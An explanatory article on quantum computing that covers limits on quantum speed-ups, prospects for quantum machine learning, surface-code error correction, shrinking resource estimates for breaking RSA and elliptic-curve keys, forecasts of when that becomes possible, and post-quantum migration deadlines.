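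Later work has mostly confirmed the pessimism about quadratic speed-ups. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites two further studies that agree, one of them on Grover's algorithm itself. Google's 2025 paper still holds that a practical advantage within the next two decades will probably require more than a quadratic speed-up. One result is encouraging for simulations based on quantum walks, the quantum version of random walks. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) estimates that, under optimistic hardware assumptions, a new method would break even in less than a day, about a million times sooner than the best earlier method of this type. The new method beats the quadratic limit, so the result supports the original advice.

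### What the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem rules out

Shor's algorithm depends on a repeating pattern, and for a long time nobody knew whether a quantum computer could give an exponential speed-up without one. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that would settle much of the question. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof that its research system had found using an unreleased Anthropic model.

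The theorem concerns how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions in superposition. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about random strings. For all but a small fraction of strings, an ordinary computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. If the quantum computer takes T looks, the ordinary one needs at most some fixed power of T looks, so never exponentially more.

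The proof turns the question into one about polynomials. After T looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, in which no term multiplies more than 2T bits together. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x4 + 0.2x1x2 + 0.1x3

Flipping the fourth bit changes f by 0.5, much more than flipping any other. An ordinary computer should therefore read that bit first. If it is 0, f lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and if it is 1, f lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so reading this one bit is enough to tell whether yes is the more likely answer.

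Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial has an influential bit, however long the string is, unless the polynomial's value hardly varies. They had already shown that, if this was true, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, work out the polynomial that remains and repeat until the value hardly varies. The conjecture itself still lacked a proof.

The result does not affect the best-known quantum speed-ups. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, objected to a widely read post that declared "the dream of quantum supremacy" dead. Shor's algorithm works on a periodic input, which is far from random, and simulating molecules usually doesn't involve looking things up in an input. Grover's quadratic speed-up is also compatible with the theorem. The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark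 Zhandry found that a quantum computer has an exponential advantage on a problem with a random input where the task is to find a solution.

Most specialists had not expected the speed-ups that the theorem rules out, so it changes few plans. It confirms that exponential speed-ups on yes-or-no questions need some special pattern in the input, at least when speed is measured by how many times the algorithm looks at the input.

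### Would quantum computers speed up AI?

Much of the hope that quantum computers will speed up AI goes back to a quantum algorithm for solving linear equations, published in 2009 by Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd. Many machine-learning methods come down to solving huge systems of these equations. The algorithm's running time grows with the logarithm of the number of equations, so doubling that number adds only a little work.

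Aaronson listed the conditions for this speed-up in an article called "Read the Fine Print". *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as four requirements. The computer needs a fast way to load the data, most of the numbers in the equations must be zero, and the system must not be too sensitive to small changes. The user must also accept limited information about the solution, because reading out all of it would cancel the speed-up.

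Loading data is a serious obstacle to using quantum computers for AI, which needs a lot of data. Hoefler and colleagues gave their imagined quantum computer an input rate of one gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 gigabits per second for the classical chip. At those rates, a terabyte takes 2.2 hours to load instead of 0.8 seconds. They concluded that quantum computers suit problems with little data and a lot of computation.

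Some promised speed-ups also disappeared when researchers found faster methods for ordinary computers. One quantum algorithm seemed exponentially faster at recommending films, provided that the viewers' ratings were stored in a convenient structure. Ewin Tang realised that an ordinary computer with a similar structure could make comparable recommendations by picking ratings at random, favouring the large ones. According to *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), the quantum advantage is therefore at most polynomial. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes a similar result for principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, where much of the apparent speed-up had come from assumptions about the input. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the remaining advantage can still be large.

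Wolf and colleagues estimated when a quantum computer would train a neural network faster than an ordinary one. They started from a proposal whose running time grows only slowly with the size of the network, then added the time needed to load the data, compute and read out the result. The quantum computer would be faster only for networks with more than 10^20 parameters and training runs longer than 10^19 seconds, or over 300 billion years. Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, less than a billionth that size, in 21 days. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it uses an older equation solver than the proposal does, but a better solver would have to improve the result enormously to matter.

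A second approach is to build neural networks out of quantum operations and train them by gradual adjustment, like ordinary ones. Tomašev and colleagues explain that the signal guiding the adjustments often shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Models that avoid this problem may be easy to simulate on an ordinary computer, which would make the quantum version pointless, but Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Hsin-Yuan Huang and others as a proven and demonstrated exception.

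The strongest case for quantum machine learning so far concerns memory. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid storing the data. The computer reads one record, rotates its qubits slightly and discards the record. Over many records, these rotations build up an approximation of the quantum input that earlier algorithms needed. Zhao and colleagues proved that a small quantum computer can sort items into two classes this way, while any classical machine needs exponentially more memory to do the same from the same amount of data. The proof doesn't assume any limits on classical algorithms, so a discovery like Tang's couldn't overturn it.

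Zhao and colleagues also simulated the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. It needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the classical methods they tested had to store ten thousand to a million times as many numbers. That is still fewer than 60 million numbers, which fit easily on a phone. The quantum computer also has to read every record, and they accept that a classical machine with enough memory may well be faster. The memory saving would matter most for streams of data too large to store. Tomašev and colleagues, who include one of Zhao's co-authors, warn that slow data loading may remain a barrier there too.

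They expect quantum computers to help AI first by producing training data. A quantum computer could calculate the properties of molecules that are hard to model or measure, and an ordinary AI model could learn from the results. This is more plausible than using quantum computers to speed up training, because it uses what they do best and needs little input. It could also limit demand for quantum computers, because a model that learns from a few quantum calculations to predict the results of others would make it unnecessary to run those others.

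### Is quantum computing a general-purpose technology?

Quantum computing clearly has one of the three marks of a general-purpose technology, continual improvement, but it isn't yet widely used. Google's researchers wrote in December 2025 that nobody had run a quantum application with a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence. They thought certified random numbers, which a user can verify are unpredictable, came closest. They described finding valuable applications outside simulation and codebreaking as a largely unsolved problem, because the algorithms with large speed-ups work only under strict conditions that commercial problems rarely meet.

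There is a reasonable case for the other answer. Chemistry and materials matter to many industries, and the same researchers have studied possible uses in fusion energy, batteries and drug discovery. Early observers of computing also failed to foresee most of its uses. The list of quantum algorithms is still growing, now with AI's help. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reported that an AI had found a fast quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The algorithm is impractical for now, but he expects it to contain ideas that will be useful more widely. Zhao and colleagues make the strongest claim, presenting machine learning on ordinary data as a broad new field for quantum advantage.

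On present evidence, quantum computing doesn't look like a general-purpose technology. A quantum computer that helped to design a better battery could affect every carmaker, but the carmakers would reorganise their work around the battery, and most would never need a quantum computer. Electric motors and microprocessors spread because nearly every business had something to turn or to calculate. Few businesses have a problem that fits the known quantum algorithms, and cheaper qubits alone wouldn't change that.

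## When quantum computers could break encryption

Faster factoring is the quantum speed-up with the clearest practical consequences, because RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can factor very large numbers. A typical RSA key today is a 2,048-bit number, 617 digits long. Many newer systems use elliptic-curve keys, which depend on a different problem called the discrete logarithm, but Shor's algorithm solves that problem too. Web traffic, encrypted messages, software updates and cryptocurrencies all rely on one or both kinds of key.

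Demonstrations so far make the threat look remote. A team from IBM and Stanford used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001, and another team factored 21 in 2012. Ordinary computers have factored much larger numbers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit (270-digit) number. Someone who judged quantum factoring by the pace of product releases would conclude that it has made no progress since 2012.

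### Why the record barely moves

Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, explained in a 2025 blog post that 15 is exceptionally easy for a quantum computer to factor. A general circuit for factoring 21 needs more than 100 times as many two-qubit operations as one for 15, and the 2012 experiment avoided most of them with shortcuts that relied on knowing the answer.

Good quantum hardware makes an error in roughly one of every thousand operations. At that rate, a program of 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of running without an error, and a program of 10,000 has about a 0.005% chance. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes around a billion *Toffoli gates*, three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time. Even if engineers made errors ten times rarer, the hardware would still be far from able to run a billion operations without an error.

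Error correction removes this limit, and the record could then jump. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) proposes solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm as an intermediate benchmark. On the hardware it assumes, that would take about 6,700 qubits and 21 minutes, while breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. A machine that reached the benchmark would have about 30% of the qubits needed to break the RSA key.

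### How error correction works

The most studied method, the *surface code*, spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of physical qubits. Some hold the data, and the others repeatedly check their neighbours for signs of an error without revealing the data. A grid of width d, called the *code distance*, has d² data qubits and d² − 1 checking qubits. A wider grid needs many more qubits, but only a longer chain of errors can corrupt its logical qubit.

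A wider grid also has more places where something can go wrong. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, sets out the *threshold theorem*: increasing the distance reduces the logical error rate only if the physical error rate is below a critical value. Above that value, adding qubits makes the logical qubit worse. For the surface code on realistic hardware, where the checks themselves can fail, the threshold is about 1%. Below it, the logical error rate per cycle of checks is roughly

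ε(d) = C / Λ^((d + 1)/2)

Here C is a constant, and Λ is the factor by which errors fall each time the distance increases by two. Λ is approximately the threshold divided by the physical error rate, so it is 1 at the threshold and about 10 when the physical error rate is 0.1%.

Google's hardware crossed the error-correction threshold between 2022 and 2024. In 2022, its distance-5 code had an error rate only about 4% lower than its distance-3 code. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) estimated that the components had to improve by at least 20% to get below the threshold. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI and collaborators measured Λ = 2.14 on the company's Willow chip. The largest code had distance 7, used 101 qubits and made an error in 0.143% of cycles. It preserved its state 2.4 times as long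 as its best physical qubit did.

Most of the benefit of better hardware arrives late. Putting Willow's figures into the formula gives C = 0.03. For the target, take an estimate from Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a study led by Google researchers. They calculate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key could take 1,200 logical qubits and 23 minutes. With a million cycles a second, that gives errors about 1.7 trillion chances to ruin the result. At distance 23, the outcome depends on the physical error rate as follows:

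| Physical error rate | Logical error rate per cycle | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 7 in a million | 0% |
| 0.25% | 1.8 in a billion | 0% |
| 0.125% | 0.44 in a trillion | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 in a trillion | 95% |

Halving the physical error rate twice makes logical errors 17 million times rarer, but the attack still fails every time. Halving it a third time makes the attack succeed about half the time.

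The same formula gives the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. A machine with Willow's Λ would need distance 69, or 9,521 physical qubits per logical qubit, to reduce logical errors to one in ten trillion. With Λ = 10, it would need distance 23, or 1,057 qubits. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) gave a figure of about 3,000 at a physical error rate of 0.1%. Babbush and colleagues' total works out to around 400 physical qubits per logical qubit, because they store idle logical qubits more densely than a plain surface code can.

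Other teams have since passed the threshold. In late 2025, researchers in China reported a Λ of about 1.4 on their Zuchongzhi 3.2 chip, and a Harvard-led team reported below-threshold performance using neutral atoms. These results strongly support the principle but don't establish that it holds at the required size. According to *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025), evidence of exponential suppression should show Λ staying above 1 and roughly constant over a range of code distances. Google measured surface codes only up to distance 7, far short of 23.

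Google also tested a simpler code, which protects against only one kind of error, up to distance 29. The improvement stopped there because, about once an hour, a burst of errors hit many qubits at once. A 23-minute attack might finish between bursts, but dozens would occur during one lasting two or three days.

### The machines needed keep getting smaller

Quantum computers are improving, and researchers keep finding ways to break the same key with less hardware. Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that under a million qubits could do it in less than a week. Both estimates assume superconducting qubits on a flat grid, with each qubit connected to its four nearest neighbours, an error rate of 0.1% and a million cycles a second. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) uses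 Gidney's hardware model and shortens the run on a million qubits from 3.10 days to 2.66.

Estimates far below a million assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 qubits would be enough because its design packs many logical qubits into one block, but each physical qubit must connect to ten others, not all of them nearby. Babbush and colleagues point out that its codes lack an efficient decoder, the software that works out which errors have occurred. The cat-qubit estimate relies on circuits that rarely suffer bit-flips, one of the two basic kinds of error, and assumes that bit-flips never happen.

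| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | RSA-2048 | 1 million | 2.66 days | Same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | Ten connections per qubit, 0.1% errors |
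| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | No bit-flips |
| Babbush and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | At most 30,000 | 1 hour | No bit-flips |

*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes another design that needs fewer qubits, this one using atoms. It splits the work among six linked processors and assumes that the links between them can deliver 100,000 entangled pairs of qubits a second.

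For the standard grid, the number of qubits required fell at least twentyfold in six years, halving about every 1.4 years. But much of that reduction came from using fewer qubits for longer. The 2019 estimate of twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, while a million qubits for 2.66 days is 64 million, so by this measure the improvement is only 2.5-fold. Needing fewer qubits still matters, because the number of qubits is the main obstacle and an attacker may be willing to wait.

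The estimates may also omit some of the resources a real machine would need. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate of a million qubits assumes a grid with no defective qubits.

Elliptic-curve keys are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA keys because they are shorter. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) cites American guidance that a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as secure against ordinary computers as a 3,072-bit RSA key. The number of logical qubits can be misleading here too. Babbush and colleagues compare their circuit, which needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, with an earlier one that needs only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates.

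A quantum computer's speed determines what an attacker could steal. A fast one can do half of the elliptic-curve calculation before the key is revealed, which leaves 9 to 12 minutes of work. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might break the key and redirect the payment before it is recorded. Computers based on trapped ions or neutral atoms run 100 to 1,000 times more slowly, and Babbush and colleagues expect the first ones to threaten only keys that stay exposed for days or longer.

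Outsiders may see less of this progress in future. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits and instead released a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows cryptographically that they have a circuit of the stated size without revealing it. Published algorithms may therefore understate what some researchers already know.

### When the two curves could meet

If a machine has M qubits and an attack requires R, exponential trends in both would close the gap in

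years = log2(R/M) / (1/Tm + 1/Tr)

Here Tm is the time machines take to double in size, and Tr is the time the requirement takes to halve. Suppose M is 1,000, R is a million and machines double every two years. With a fixed requirement, machines reach it after 20 years. If the requirement also halves every 1.4 years, they reach it after about eight. The requirement can't keep halving indefinitely, though, because every calculation needs some minimum number of qubits.

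It is hard to estimate from past machines when quantum computers could break encryption, because qubit counts alone can make progress look too fast or too slow. IBM's largest chip grew from 65 qubits in 2020 to 1,121 in 2023, doubling about every nine or ten months, but even a thousand qubits are useless for breaking keys if their error rates are above the threshold for error correction. IBM then concentrated on a smaller design with lower error rates, which had 156 qubits in 2024. Google announced a 72-qubit chip in 2018 and had only reached 105 qubits with Willow in 2024, but in those years it brought its error rates below the threshold.

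### Proposed quantum versions of Moore's law

Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum lab and is one of Babbush's co-authors, proposed a much steeper trend in 2019. *Neven's law* holds that quantum computers are gaining on ordinary ones at a doubly exponential rate, following the pattern

2^(2^n) = 4, 16, 256, 65,536, ...

Neven's reasoning combined two kinds of exponential growth. Each additional qubit can double the work an ordinary computer must do to simulate a quantum computer, and the number of good qubits was also growing exponentially. Neven had seen an ordinary laptop reproduce his lab's calculations in December 2018, but two months later, reproducing the lab's calculations required Google's large server network.

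The claim of a second exponential is weak, as the growth from 72 to 105 qubits shows. Google's benchmark results don't establish it either. In 2019 Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match its chip at sampling from random circuits, and in 2024 it estimated 10^25 years for Willow. Two estimates are too few to distinguish a doubly exponential trend from an ordinary exponential one, and other researchers soon found much faster classical methods for the 2019 task. The task also has no direct bearing on encryption, and a chip can outperform a supercomputer at it while making far too many errors to factor a large number.

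In 2020, Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated more carefully by combining the number of physical qubits and the error rate into one index and extending its exponential trend. For superconducting machines, they gave less than a 5% chance of a proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and less than a 5% chance of a machine that could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key before 2039.

Willow's result in 2024 is some evidence against the first forecast. Willow stored one logical qubit rather than computing with several, so the forecast didn't clearly fail, but the hardware was further along than such a low probability suggested. The second forecast is still open. Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated the hardware, but the machine size required has since fallen by a factor of 20. That has the same effect as more than four doublings of machine size, so their date should now be earlier. They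 also had only a short record, and forecasts from short records have wide errors even for technologies that improve steadily.

Surveys of specialists give earlier dates. In 2024, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani surveyed 32 experts for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation. The experts' average probability of a machine that could break a 2,048-bit RSA key within ten years was between 19% and 34%, depending on how one reads the ranges they chose. That was slightly higher than the previous year's 17–31%. The survey predates the estimates that such a machine would need fewer than a million qubits. Townsend (2026), in *Quantum and Cybersecurity*, calls the arrival of such a machine "Q-Day", though a machine that took a month to break each key would threaten most people only gradually.

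### Mosca's inequality

Organisations don't have to wait for a code-breaking machine before they replace vulnerable systems. *Post-quantum cryptography* runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, quantum computers can't solve quickly. The American standards agency NIST published its first standards for it in 2024. Mosca's rule for when to start is that an organisation is already too late if

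x + y > z

where x is how long its data must stay secret, y is how long migration will take and z is the time until a machine can break the old system. The rule depends on attackers recording encrypted traffic now and decrypting it later. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, says adversaries are already doing this.

If a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years (x), its migration will take four (y), and a capable machine arrives in 12 (z), the hospital is two years late, because 10 + 4 exceeds 12 by two. Records it sends in the first two years will no longer be sensitive when the machine arrives, but an attacker will be able to read those from the last two years of the migration while they are still sensitive. The number of years of exposed traffic is therefore x + y − z, up to a maximum of y. If the machine arrived in ten years, all four years of traffic would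 be exposed.

A faster migration reduces y but doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. This makes the inequality more useful than a single predicted date. If the records are sensitive enough, the hospital should hurry even if it thinks a machine within 12 years is unlikely.

Digital signatures prove who issued a message or a piece of software. Recording old signatures, unlike recording encrypted messages, is little use, because a forger needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery. For a signature, x is how long people will rely on it. That can be a long time, because the part of a device that checks the signatures on its software may be impossible to update after purchase.

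Official deadlines mostly fall between 2030 and 2035:

| Organisation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must support post-quantum methods from 2027; older systems that can't are to go by 2030 |
| Most important US civilian government systems | End of 2030 for agreeing encryption keys; end of 2031 for signatures |
| United Kingdom | 2031 for the highest priorities; 2035 for everything |
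| European Union | End of 2030 for high-risk uses; 2035 for as much of the rest as feasible |

The civilian American dates come from a June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026), which also calls for a rule requiring government contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Under the experts' 2024 estimates, a code-breaking machine will probably arrive after those dates. Meeting them would still leave exposed any information that must stay secret for ten years if such a machine appeared before 2040.

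### Weaknesses that AI found

Advances other than quantum hardware can also shorten z. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost of forging signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and found a cheaper way to factor such keys. The new methods run on ordinary computers. Keys of this size are old but still in use, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these methods.

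A potentially more serious disclosure followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing its own unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and are not new. Neither company has published its methods, so outsiders can't judge how severe the flaws are. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But both companies have moved their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and the NSA (2026) has told operators of national security systems to speed up theirs immediately.

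The new systems also have risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, which several post-quantum standards rely on. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes this research as a theoretical quantum attack that only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the standards. The NSA left its lattice-based recommendations unchanged, and it advises buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to change algorithms again.
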